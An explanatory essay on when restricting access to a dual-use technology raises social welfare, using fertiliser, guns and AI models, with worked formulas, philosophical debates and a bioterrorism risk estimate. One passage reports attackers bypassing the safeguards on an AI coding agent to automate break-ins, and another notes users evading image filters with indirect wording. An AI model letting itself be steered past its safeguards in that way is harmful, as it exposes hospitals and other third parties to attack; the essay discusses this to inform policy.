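# When restricting access to a dangerous general technology raises social welfare

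## How a useful technology can harm people who do not use it

A general technology has many uses, and access for one use usually gives access for others. Most of these uses harm nobody, but a few can injure people who never bought the technology and had no say in its sale. Someone, usually a government or the seller, then has to decide whether to let everyone have it, limit it to certain users or uses, delay its release, or withhold it from everyone. Welfare economics, which weighs gains and losses across a whole society, supplies most of the tools for that decision.

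Farmers spread ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, for example, but bomb-makers turn it into explosives. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), people can legally buy chemicals used in home-made explosives in hardware, drug and garden shops or online, because the chemicals have so many legitimate uses.

### Surplus, harm and welfare

Suppose a farmer would pay up to $50 for a bag of fertiliser that sells for $30 and costs the seller $22 to make and deliver. The farmer gains $20 and the seller gains $8. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) measures these gains the same way and calls them consumer surplus and producer surplus. Together they make up the private surplus, which is what users and sellers gain from the technology beyond what it costs them. Here the private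 surplus is $28 a bag, or $28 million a year if a million farmers each buy one bag a year.

Now suppose that in an average year one more buyer builds a bomb, which does $20 million of damage to people in the street. The $30 price does not reflect this damage, so the damage is a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. Social welfare is the private surplus plus any benefits to others, minus the harm to others and the cost of any policy. With no policy and no benefits to others, the fertiliser trade adds $28 million minus $20 million, or $8 million a year, to social welfare.

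The EPA's glossary describes an externality as an effect that is both unintentional and uncompensated. A bombing is intentional, but a rule on access would govern the sale, and the seller intends no harm. The definition used here therefore departs from the standard one by leaving intention out.

The harm can go uncounted even if nobody in the trade is callous. The seller compares the price with the cost of making and delivering the bag, and that cost does not include hospital bills. The farmer's bag hurts no one, so the farmer has no harm to consider. The bomber knows about the harm and wants it. A worried seller could question customers and turn some away, but this takes time and loses sales, and the people it protects are strangers who pay the seller nothing.

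The EPA's example of such harm is a factory whose pollution makes the households downwind ill. Because the factory leaves those costs out of its decisions, it produces too much, meaning that its last units cost society more than buyers would pay for them. Each tonne of the factory's output brings some pollution with it, while the harm from fertiliser comes from one buyer in a million. The harm may average $20 a bag, but almost every bag causes none and a few cause far more.

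### Pigou's charge and Coase's bargain

Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of this problem in *The Economics of Welfare*. He considered cases in which one person serves another for payment and in doing so harms third parties who cannot obtain compensation. His examples include a game estate whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land, a factory in a residential quarter and motor cars that wear out the roads. Alcohol is his closest example to fertiliser. Borrowing a remark from Bernard Shaw, Pigou held that the drink trade's accounts should include the cost of the extra "policemen and prisons" it makes necessary, although many drinkers cause no trouble. He argued that the two parties cannot fix the problem by writing a better contract, because the harm falls on people outside it, but that the state can, most obviously with a tax.

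The ideal tax equals the harm. If each unit of output does $20 of damage, a $20 charge makes the producer face the full cost, so only units worth more than their full cost are made. This works well for smoke. A $20 charge on fertiliser raises the full cost of a bag from $22 to $42. A farmer who values a bag at $40 stops buying, although that bag would have hurt nobody, and the bomber pays the extra $20 and carries on. The correct charge would be $20 million on one bag and nothing on the rest, but no shopkeeper can tell which bag that is. Pigou faced a similar difficulty and rejected a special tax on income from foreign investment because only some of those investments did the damage he had in mind.

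Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that restraining a person who does harm also harms that person. He therefore thought economists in Pigou's tradition were asking the wrong question when they asked how to restrain the person. The task, he wrote, is "to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023). Protecting passers-by from bombs harms farmers, so a decision has to count the harm to both groups.

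Coase then showed that the two sides could sometimes settle the matter themselves. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's crops, and the third steer in the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher keeps the third steer only when it brings in more than its other costs plus $3. If the law does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the rancher to give up the steer, and the rancher loses that money by keeping it. Keeping the steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the law determines only who pays whom.

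By bargaining, people can also reach solutions that a simple charge would not produce. Suppose the field yields a crop worth $12 that costs $10 to grow, and the cattle do $3 of damage to it. The farmer makes $2 from planting and the rancher pays $3 in compensation, so both gain if the rancher pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field empty. The Coase theorem states that if property rights are clear and the parties can bargain freely, they reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start.

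Coase recognised that bargaining takes time and money, because the parties have to find each other, explain what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Almost all these steps fail in the case of fertiliser and bombs.

The rancher can harm only one neighbour, but a bomber might hit anyone. Spread over a country of 50 million people, the $20 million of expected harm comes to 40 cents each per year, which is too little for anyone to negotiate over. Each person would also do better to let the others pay for a deal that protects everyone. Before the explosion, nobody knows who the victims will be, and neither they nor the police can identify the one dangerous buyer. The whole population would therefore need an agreement with all one million buyers, nearly all of whom plan no harm that they could be paid to give up. A farmer whose crops are trampled one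 season can make a new offer before the next, but someone killed by a bomb has no second chance to bargain. Compensation through the courts is a separate remedy with its own limits.

Paying people not to do harm can also encourage more people to threaten it. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge the herd to extract a bigger payment, but he treated this as manoeuvring before a deal, with no effect in the long run. That is hard to believe of bombs, because offering money to would-be bombers would attract people who had never thought of building one, and no inspector could confirm that they had given up the idea.

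Coase thought government rules were most likely to help in cases like the smoke nuisance, which involve many people and where private dealing costs too much. But he did not think a failed market always calls for a rule. Officials make mistakes, come under political pressure, and apply general rules to some cases they plainly do not fit. Doing nothing is also an option, and he thought it would often cost less. So the failure of bargaining is a reason to consider restricting access, but deciding whether to do so requires comparing the alternatives.

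### What counts as an improvement

Any rule on access will leave someone worse off. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, distinguished changes that benefit some people and harm no one from changes that have both winners and losers. The first kind, called a Pareto improvement, is a gain from any point of view. The second is harder to judge because adding one person's gain to another's loss requires a common measure, and Hicks could see no unambiguous one.

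The encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics* traces the Kaldor-Hicks criterion to an argument about the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's duties on imported grain. The repeal cost landlords money, and Roy Harrod said that the country's gain exceeded their loss only if everyone affected was treated as in some sense equal. Nicholas Kaldor replied that this assumption was unnecessary, because a change is an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers. Kaldor's test and a companion test from John Hicks make up the criterion, which underlies the benefit-cost analysis that government agencies carry out.

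"Welfare improvement" here means a change whose gains exceed its losses, whether or not the winners compensate the losers. The stricter Pareto standard, which requires that no one be made worse off, would rule out almost any change in policy. Requiring a licence to buy fertiliser will eventually prevent an honest farmer from buying it, and abolishing the requirement will expose some passer-by to a bomb, so a government that accepted only Pareto improvements could neither introduce the requirement nor remove it.

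Glick and Lozada, two economists at the University of Utah, write that scholars outside the field of law and economics have long known the looser test to be "riddled with logical inconsistencies and ethical failures". They object even more strongly to adding up surplus. The ethical complaint has force here because the compensation is hypothetical, and a bomb's victims receive none of the farmers' gains. Adding up what people would pay also gives more weight to the wishes of the rich, who can offer more for the same benefit. A welfare improvement therefore means that total gains exceed total losses, but the people who lose may still have been treated unfairly. The totals still matter, because a policy that loses more than it gains needs some other strong argument in its favour.

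### Open access, restriction, ban and delay

Under open access, anyone can buy the technology and use it as they like, subject to ordinary criminal law. A restriction limits who may use it or what they may use it for, and leaves other uses open. A ban prohibits everyone from using it. A delay prohibits either everyone or the general public from using it for a period, after which one of the other policies applies.

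The fertiliser figures show how the ranking can change. Suppose a licensing scheme costs $3 million a year to run, stops three would-be bombers in four, and wrongly turns away one honest farmer in twenty, which destroys $1.4 million of private surplus. Suppose also that a ban costs nothing to enforce and that no bomber finds another ingredient. Social welfare, in millions of dollars a year, then depends on the harm that open access would bring:

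| Policy | Harm of $2 million | Harm of $20 million | Harm of $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 26 | 8 | −12 |
| Licence | 23.1 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the harm is small, the licence costs more than it saves. When the harm is $20 million, the licence is better than both open access and a ban. At $40 million, a ban is better than open access, but the licence is still the best of the three. That last result depends on how many bombers the licence stops. If it stopped only one in four, welfare under the licence would be minus $6.4 million at that level of harm, and a ban would be best.

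Like a ban, a year's delay produces no net benefit while it lasts. Compared with open access, it gives up $8 million if the yearly harm is $20 million and saves $12 million if the harm is $40 million. Its main advantage is that the authorities can use the year to prepare, for example by setting up the licence.

### Where AI models fit

A large AI model is a general technology because the same model writes software, finds flaws in software and answers questions in biology. An engineer who wants to repair a hospital's network and a thief who wants to break into it may both ask the model for a list of the network's weak points.

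The developer collects fees from its customers and pays to train and run the model. But if a customer uses the model to rob a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, who may never have dealt with the developer. Broadly similar attacks have happened. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a large espionage campaign, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's coding agent and used it to automate major stages of their break-ins.

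The developer bears part of the damage through lost reputation, lawsuits or new regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that this part is too small to make companies spend as much on prevention as society would want. They compared AI with a car that has faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the buyer. Their example of misuse was facial recognition. A company might prefer to sell a system that nobody can abuse, but if no regulation forbids the abuse and the company is not liable for it, the safeguards may cost the company more than they bring in. To use invented figures again, a safeguard that costs $5 million and prevents $20 million of damage is worth having, but a developer that looks only at profit will leave it out if it would have borne only $2 million of that damage.

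Askell and colleagues consider this profit-only company an unrealistic worst case, because the people who run and work at AI companies care about what their products do. They leave open the empirical question of how much that concern makes up for the missing incentive.

Customers that build AI into their own business face the same gap. In Choi's mathematical model, a firm weighs its gain from giving an AI system wide access to its data against its expected loss from a break-in. The firm's profit does not include losses to outsiders. When Choi counts those losses, there are more situations in which society would want firms to deploy a more capable system less widely. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue more generally in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI's harms fall mostly on people who did not cause them, though their main examples are electricity bills near data centres and lost work for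 artists. They favour taxes as one remedy, but warn that many of the harms are hard to measure and that firms can move their computing to places with lower taxes.

A shopkeeper who sells fertiliser cannot see what the customer does with it after the sale. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can see what customers ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts, so it can restrict uses as well as users. It gives up that ability if it publishes the model's parameters, known as open weights, because anyone can then download and run them and the developer cannot recall them.

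## Testing whether a restriction raises welfare

Replacing the invented fertiliser figures with letters gives a test for any general technology, and shows which quantities matter most.

### The welfare of each policy

Suppose S safe users want the technology and each gains v, counting the seller's profit. Another D users are dangerous. Each of these gains g and causes expected harm of h to others, where h is larger than g. Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability, so a user with a one in ten chance of doing $200 million of damage causes expected harm of $20 million. h includes only the harm that access adds, so it excludes damage the same person would have done anyway with other tools.

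Under open access the safe users gain S × v in total, and each dangerous user subtracts h − g. Welfare is therefore:

S × v − D × (h − g)

A ban again yields zero, provided that it costs nothing to enforce and nobody gets round it.

A restriction stops a share d of the dangerous users, wrongly excludes a share f of the safe ones, and costs K to run. Welfare is then:

(1 − f) × S × v − (1 − d) × D × (h − g) − K

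The shares d and f depend on how well the rule tells the two groups apart. A dangerous user who finds an equally good substitute does not count towards d. K covers the staff who check applications and the time honest applicants spend on forms. If a million applicants each spend an hour they value at $30, that time adds $30 million to K.

To compare the restriction with open access, subtract the open-access expression from the restriction's. Most of the terms cancel, and the restriction is better if:

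d × D × (h − g) > f × S × v + K

The left side is the harm that the restriction prevents, less the gains of the people it stops. The right side is what safe users lose through wrongful exclusion, plus the running cost. Since a ban yields zero, the restriction is better than a ban if:

(1 − f) × S × v > (1 − d) × D × (h − g) + K

For a restriction to improve on a ban, the gains of the safe users who keep their access have to exceed the net harm it fails to prevent plus its running cost. A restriction has to meet this condition as well as improve on open access, because one that improves on open access may still be worse than a ban.

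### A worked example

Imagine a technology that a million people want to use. Of these, 999,900 are safe and would gain $1,000 each from using it. The other 100 are dangerous, and each would gain $10,000 and cause expected harm of $20 million. A screening rule stops 80% of the dangerous users and wrongly excludes 2% of the safe ones. For simplicity, assume the rule costs nothing to run.

The safe users' gains under open access come to $999.9 million. The dangerous users do $2,000 million of harm and gain $1 million, so welfare is minus $999.1 million. Under the screening rule, the safe users keep 98% of their gains, or $979.9 million, and a fifth of the net harm gets through, or $399.8 million. That leaves $580.1 million. The table also shows what happens if each dangerous user causes only $2 million of expected harm, and adds perfect screening, which would stop every dangerous user and no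 safe one. Welfare is in millions of dollars:

| Policy | h = $20 million | h = $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | −999.1 | 800.9 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Restriction (d = 80%, f = 2%) | 580.1 | 940.1 |
| Perfect screening | 999.9 | 999.9 |

The restriction is the best practicable policy in both columns, but the second-best policy differs. When h is $20 million, a ban is second best, so the restriction mainly has to let little harm through. If it stopped fewer than 51% of the dangerous users, a ban would be better. It could make many more mistakes about safe users, since f could rise to 60% before a ban became better.

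When h is $2 million, a ban is worse than open access. The restriction prevents $159.2 million of net harm, while safe users' gains total $999.9 million, so it raises welfare only if f, the share of safe users it turns away, is below 15.9% (159.2/999.9). Running costs also matter more than at the higher level of harm. A cost of $140 per applicant would make the restriction worse than open access, whereas at the higher level of harm it would still be worth having at $500 per applicant.

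With the same d and f, the restriction is the best of the three policies when h is between about $260,000 and $49 million. Below that range, open access is better because the harm is too small to justify turning anyone away. Above it, a ban is better because the harm that the restriction fails to prevent outweighs the benefits of access. The restriction's advantage is greatest when h is about $10 million, where it yields about $780 million and the other two policies yield roughly nothing.

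That range exists only if d is larger than f. A rule that refuses safe and dangerous people at the same rate is a lottery, which reduces the gains and the harm of open access in the same proportion. It is worse than open access if open access does more good than harm, and worse than a ban if open access does more harm than good. If the rule costs K to run, d must exceed f by at least K divided by the safe users' total gains.

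*The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) gives prescription narcotics and ammonium nitrate as real cases from opposite ends of the range. Restricting every use of a technology also burdens its good uses, but society accepts this for prescription narcotics because their good uses are so limited. Narcotics might need different treatment if they were also an important fertiliser. The law permits ammonium nitrate, which is an important fertiliser, under strict regulation.

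### The same choice in medicine

Doctors can treat everyone, treat no one, or treat only the patients who test positive. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains a method for choosing among the three. Its example is men whose blood test suggests a raised risk of prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has the aggressive kind that benefits from early treatment. A biopsy can find it, but is painful and carries a risk of sepsis. A further test flags 40% of the men with aggressive cancer and 10% of the others.

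Suppose a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Among 100 men, ten of whom have aggressive cancer, the further test finds four of the cancers and sends nine other men for unnecessary biopsies. Those nine biopsies cancel out one of the cancers found, so the net benefit is the same as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving all 100 men a biopsy would find all ten cancers, but the 90 unnecessary biopsies would reduce the net benefit to zero.

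Refusing access corresponds to doing the biopsy. In the running example, stopping one dangerous user saves $19.99 million and refusing one safe user loses $1,000, so it is worth refusing up to 19,990 safe people to stop one dangerous one. This means refusing anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above about 1 in 20,000. The average applicant's chance is 1 in 10,000, which is why a ban is better than open access. If h is only $2 million, the cut-off rises to about 1 in 2,000, and open access is better than a ban because the average applicant is well below the cut-off.

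### Dangerous users who differ from one another

The running example treats all 100 dangerous users as equally harmful. Suppose instead that 90 are amateurs who cause $2 million of expected harm each and 10 are professionals who cause $182 million each. The total is still $2,000 million. If the rule stops 80 amateurs and no professionals, it still stops 80% of the dangerous users but prevents only 8% of the harm. Welfare is then minus $859.9 million, a little better than open access and far worse than a ban. Welfare depends on the share of harm that a restriction prevents, so counting the people it turns away can be badly misleading.

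This pattern is plausible because the most capable attackers are often the hardest to keep out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of open weights, points out that a state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal a model that its developer withholds, or use a comparable foreign one. The paper therefore compares policies separately for each actor. Applying this approach to the test means calculating d × D × (h − g) for each group and adding up the results.

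### Whether a dangerous user's gain should count

Because the test subtracts g from h, a bomber's satisfaction counts slightly in favour of selling the bomber fertiliser. Economists have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether such satisfaction should count.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated crime as one of many activities that harm outsiders, and defined its net damage to society as the harm it does minus what offenders gain. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, asked what evidence there was that society places any value on the pleasure someone takes in a murder, a rape or an arson. He allowed that a few crimes might benefit other people, such as an arson that warms the neighbouring houses, but thought such benefits too small and rare to matter.

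*Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli 2021) reviews the later debate. Lewin and Trumbull sided with Stigler, arguing that calling an act criminal already expresses a judgement that it has no social value. David Friedman replied that an economist who first sorts people into the deserving and the undeserving has assumed the conclusion, because any rule against the undeserving will then look efficient. Steven Shavell took a middle position. He thought society tends to give little weight to the pleasure an offender takes in the victim's suffering, but is more likely to count other gains, such as a speeding driver's early arrival.

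Miceli favours counting offenders' gains when deciding which acts to prohibit, because the law determines who is the offender and who is the victim when it chooses whom to protect. People who break an unjust law in protest, for example, are offenders only because that law exists. This is a good reason not to dismiss every lawbreaker's interests, but it gives little reason to count the gains of someone who wants to blow up a street.

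Whether we count the dangerous users' gains makes almost no difference to the running example. Leaving them out lowers welfare under the restriction from $580.1 million to $579.9 million. If h is $2 million, the highest acceptable f rises from 15.9% to 16.0%. The gains are tiny compared with the harm, as they would be for most bombings or attacks on hospitals.

Theft is different because the thief gains what the victim loses. Suppose each of the 100 dangerous users spends $1 million on a crime that steals $20 million, for a gain of $19 million. Becker's definition of net harm subtracts this gain from the victim's loss, so each crime causes only $1 million of net harm and open access is worth $899.9 million. If the thieves' gains do not count, open access is worth minus $1,000.1 million. Whether those gains count determines whether open access is better than a ban, but the restriction is better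 than both in either case.

Becker had a reason to think such large net gains are unusual. If theft is competitive, the time, equipment and risk it takes will be worth about as much as what thieves steal, so victims' losses roughly measure the resources wasted. If a new technology suddenly made theft easier, those losses could exceed the resources wasted for a while.

One way to handle the disagreement is to give offenders' gains a weight between zero and one and see whether the ranking changes. McDonald's *Crime and Punishment* (1987) adapts Becker's theory in this way, with separate weights for victims, offenders and other citizens.

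### Two ratios for AI misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) apply similar reasoning to AI models in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses also hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They define misuse as intentional harm, so their framework excludes careless users who endanger others, though the test above would count such users as dangerous. They suggest judging a measure by two ratios.

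The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use, both including effects on outsiders. In the running example it is 2.0, or 0.2 if h is $2 million. A ratio above 1 means misuse does more harm than legitimate use does good.

The Targetedness Ratio compares a measure's effect on misuse with its effect on legitimate use, but Anderljung and Hazell define it in two incompatible ways. Their verbal definition divides the percentage fall in the value of use by the percentage fall in the harm from misuse, while their equation is the inverse. For a rule that stops 80% of misuse and 2% of legitimate use, the equation gives 40 and the verbal definition gives 0.025. The equation must be what they intend, because they describe measures that barely affect legitimate use as having a high Targetedness Ratio, whereas the verbal definition gives the highest scores to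 the worst-targeted measures.

They split the Targetedness Ratio into two factors. The first is the chance that a measure catches a misuse, divided by the chance that it wrongly flags a legitimate use. The second is the share of harm the measure prevents when it catches a misuse, divided by the share of value lost when it flags a legitimate use. In the running example both shares are 100%, so the second factor is 1. If the rule only halved the harm done by the people it caught, while wrongly flagged users still lost everything, the ratio would fall from 40 to 20.

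Anderljung and Hazell then multiply the two ratios together. In the test's notation, the Value Ratio is D × h ÷ (S × v) and the Targetedness Ratio is d ÷ f, so the product is d × D × h ÷ (f × S × v). It is above 1 when the harm prevented exceeds what safe users lose. This is the condition for a restriction to improve on open access, except that it leaves out g and K. In the running example the product is 80, or 8 if h is $2 million.

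The product does not show whether a ban would be better. Suppose h is $20 million and a weaker rule stops 40% of the dangerous users and excludes 1% of the safe ones. Its Targetedness Ratio is still 40 and the product is still 80, but it lets through so much harm that welfare is minus $209.5 million, so a ban would be better. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends measuring how far default safeguards deter misuse separately from how far they hamper legitimate work. Separate measurements matter because rules with the same ratio of d to f can have very different results, as these two do.

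Anderljung and Hazell address bans and running costs in their discussion instead. They write that if a system does more harm than good, the possibility that a restriction will destroy its entire value is not a drawback. Their example is DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs. They also argue that a large absolute harm justifies spending more on a well-targeted measure, even when the value of legitimate uses exceeds the harm from misuse. Drug-discovery software that could also design new poisons is such a case. In the test, this means that a larger D × h can justify a larger K.

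They expect the filters on image-generating models to flag many more harmless requests than harmful ones. A filter might reject any request that contains the words "breast stroke" and still allow violent pictures that the user describes indirectly. But a restriction can raise welfare even when most of its refusals are mistakes. The screening rule in the running example refuses 19,998 safe users and only 80 dangerous ones, and still raises welfare by almost $1.6 billion compared with open access. The stronger complaint about the image filters is that people who want violent pictures can get round them, which lowers d.

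Both S × v and D × h should also include indirect effects. Anderljung and Hazell mention that denying academics access to the most advanced models would reduce society's ability to scrutinise those models, so v is larger than what the academics would pay for access. Stopping misuse can also make legitimate use more valuable. Email would be worth less to everyone if companies did not invest in spam filters, because people would receive 300 times as much spam, by one estimate Anderljung and Hazell cite.

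### People with both kinds of use

Many people do not stay in one group. An engineer may use an AI model for ordinary work all year and then, after a quarrel, use it once to break into a former employer's network. If each of the 100 dangerous users in the running example also had $1,000 worth of harmless uses, stopping 80 of them would lose another $80,000 in benefits, which is tiny compared with the harm prevented.

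The difficulty is greater when nobody is predictably dangerous. Suppose the 100 attacks came at random from the whole million, so that each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying one out. A rule that screened people would refuse future attackers and everyone else at the same rate, like the lottery described above. A rule that screened uses might still work, because a request to break into a network looks different from the rest of the engineer's work. In such cases S and D should count uses instead of users.

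*Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) has a more flexible model, in which each person has two separate traits, how much they want a good and how much each unit they consume benefits others. The paper covers only goods that benefit others, but the same approach works for harm. Each person or use has its own value and expected harm, and an ideal rule would refuse those whose expected harm exceeds their value. The test above is the special case with only two combinations of value and harm.

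### Who bears the losses

When h is $20 million, the restriction in the running example costs 19,998 safe people $1,000 each, or about $20 million in all, and prevents about $1.6 billion of net harm to strangers. The restriction satisfies the Kaldor-Hicks criterion because the strangers could compensate the excluded users 80 times over, but nothing obliges them to do so.

Handfield's *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* sets out the Principle of Compensation proposed by Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for defending a minimal state. If a rule forbids an act that only might harm others, the people it protects must compensate the people it restricts for the disadvantage. On Handfield's reading, the payment follows a general standard and need not match each person's own loss, so a flat sum for every wrongly excluded user might be enough. Nozick thought nothing was owed to people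 who propose a risky act only so that others will pay them to give it up. An actual scheme would need that exception, because paying $1,000 for every refusal of access would attract people who only wanted the money. The principle would be hard to apply, though, since Nozick admitted he had no theory of what counts as a disadvantage.

If the people a restriction excludes are not compensated, the agency that runs it may give too little weight to their losses. Stigler observed that law enforcement agencies do not fully take into account the costs they impose on those they regulate, and he thought the cost of criminal justice should in principle include reimbursing acquitted defendants for their legal expenses. An agency that is blamed for every attack but never for a wrongful refusal will set f too high, just as a seller who does not pay for the harm will sell too freely.

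The losses may also fall mainly on the people least able to bear them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that controlled access to an AI model can exclude users through its price or eligibility rules. McDonald's weights can reflect this. If each dollar that excluded users lose counts three times, the restriction in the running example still passes easily when h is $20 million. When h is $2 million, the highest acceptable f falls from 15.9% to 5.3%.

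### Rights

Some philosophers think adding up gains and losses is the wrong way to decide such questions. They have developed the argument furthest for guns, which also have safe users, dangerous users and victims who never agreed to the risk.

In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Michael Huemer imagines a killer who breaks into a woman's house. She would have defended herself successfully with her gun, but the killer's accomplice snatches it, and she dies. Huemer considers the accomplice's act nearly as bad as murder, and thinks a government that bans guns does the same to everyone who would have used one in self-defence. He thinks a ban could still be right, but only if it prevented many times more harm than it caused to the people whose rights it violated.

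The test can allow for this by multiplying the losses of those people by some factor. In the running example, the restriction prevents 80 times as much harm as the excluded users lose, or 8 times if h is $2 million. A government that multiplied their losses by ten would therefore accept the restriction at the higher level of harm and reject it at the lower one. But most wrongful exclusions do not violate a right of the kind in Huemer's example, where the victim loses her life. A farmer who cannot buy fertiliser loses money. The objection matters most when safe users need the technology to protect themselves, as a hospital might need an AI model to find weaknesses in its own network. In that case, v should also include the harm from attacks that these users would have prevented.

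Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan object that if a gun ban makes each person safer overall, it violates nobody's right to security. Huemer answers that a ban does not make each person safer. If a woman's violent former husband outweighs her by 70 pounds and neither of them can buy a gun, she will be at his mercy.

Crummett and Swenson's *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* agrees with Huemer about that woman, but argues that a ban can be justified because the government does not know in advance whom the ban will leave defenceless. The paper borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a sixth is on a footbridge above the track. All six are inside suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop the trolley and save the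 other five. It would cut each person's risk of death from five in six to one in six, so someone who cared about all six would push. Crummett and Swenson conclude that a gun law need only make people safer on average, given what the government knows, with whatever exceptions are feasible for special circumstances.

Huemer describes a case that supports the opposite conclusion, in which a sheriff can prevent a deadly riot by framing the owner of a certain car for a crime, without knowing who the owner is. Given what the sheriff knows, the frame-up lowers every resident's risk, yet Huemer expects almost everyone to think it wrong. The odds work the same way as in Hare's case, so anyone who would push the suitcase but not frame the owner has to find a difference between the cases other than the odds.

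*Against Gun Bans and Restrictive Licensing* extends the objection from bans to licences that officials can refuse at their discretion. It argues that even if guns do more harm than good overall, neither policy is justified as an initial reaction. Licensing faces a further objection because Crummett and Swenson's defence depends on the government not knowing who will lose. Officials who refuse every applicant without a registered business know from the start what kind of person they will turn away, though they can give those people an exemption or a right of appeal.

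## Estimating the harm that access adds

Nobody can observe h, the harm that access adds for each dangerous user, before the technology is available, so analysts break h into parts that are easier to estimate.

Let N be the number of people who could turn the technology against others, and a the chance that each of them tries in a given year. An attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without the technology and p₁ with it, and a success does damage L. The harm that access adds in a year is:

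N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × L

N × a is the number of people who try, which is D in the test. The remaining factors, (p₁ − p₀) × L, are h.

### Why the rise in success matters

Subtracting the damage that people would have done anyway can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a bomber would succeed 60% of the time with fertiliser and 50% of the time with other ingredients. Refusing the fertiliser lowers the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, so multiplying the damage by 60% would overstate the benefit of refusal sixfold.

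Access may add little to the harm that the most capable attackers do. If it raises an expert's chance of success from 60% to 62% and a novice's from 1% to 11%, it adds five times as much expected harm per novice attempt as per expert attempt, provided that their successes do equal damage.

Access can also persuade more people to attempt an attack, or make each successful attack more damaging. The analyst then has to multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, both with and without access, and take the difference. This also accounts for attackers who change their plans. If someone gives up a bomb plot to work on a virus, the harm the bomb would have done counts as harm without access. So does any harm an attacker could do with a rival product.

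### Low, middle and high estimates

The middle column below shows one set of inputs that gives the running example's 100 dangerous users and $20 million of expected harm per user. The other columns use more optimistic and more pessimistic inputs.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could misuse it (N) | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance that each tries in a year (a) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
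| Success without access (p₀) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Success with access (p₁) | 4% | 12% | 27% |
| Damage from a success (L) | $50 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Added harm per person who tries (h) | $1 million | $20 million | $250 million |
| Added harm per year | $50 million | $2 billion | $50 billion |

The best policy depends on which column of inputs is used. With the low inputs, the screening rule from the running example is better than open access by only about $20 million a year, so a modest operating cost would make it worse than open access. With the middle inputs, the rule is clearly the best policy. With the high inputs, so much harm gets past the rule that welfare under it is minus $9 billion, so a ban is best.

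Every input is within a factor of five of its middle value, yet the low total is 40 times smaller than the middle one and the high total is 25 times larger. But multiplying all the worst values together exaggerates the spread. If the three inputs that vary are independent, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of being as bad as its high value, the chance that all three are is 1 in 8,000. Analysts therefore often run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to see how the results are distributed.

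### A calculation for epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes this kind of estimate for "lone wolf" attackers, meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The risk is that they build a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti estimates how this risk would change if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan.

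The table gives Righetti's central inputs without and with such AI. The last row multiplies the others.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
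| Expected releases per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.044 | 0.0007 → 0.013 |

The practical obstacles include police detection and the checks that some companies make on orders for DNA. (Righetti's summary table labels that row as the share of attackers caught or stopped, but the totals make sense only if it is the share who get through.)

People with doctorates account for about 70% of expected releases without AI, but graduates account for more than 60% with it, because there are so many of them and their chance of success rises elevenfold.

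Righetti put the chance that a release grows into an epidemic at 20%. In the simulation, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. AI that also helped attackers discover new viruses could raise expected deaths to 50,000 a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimates rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year.

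Some reviewers pointed out that the steps are not independent. Someone persistent enough to succeed in the laboratory is probably also better than average at avoiding the police. The third row should therefore apply to people who have already succeeded at the second step, so Righetti raised its values. An analyst who ignored the connection would underestimate the risk.

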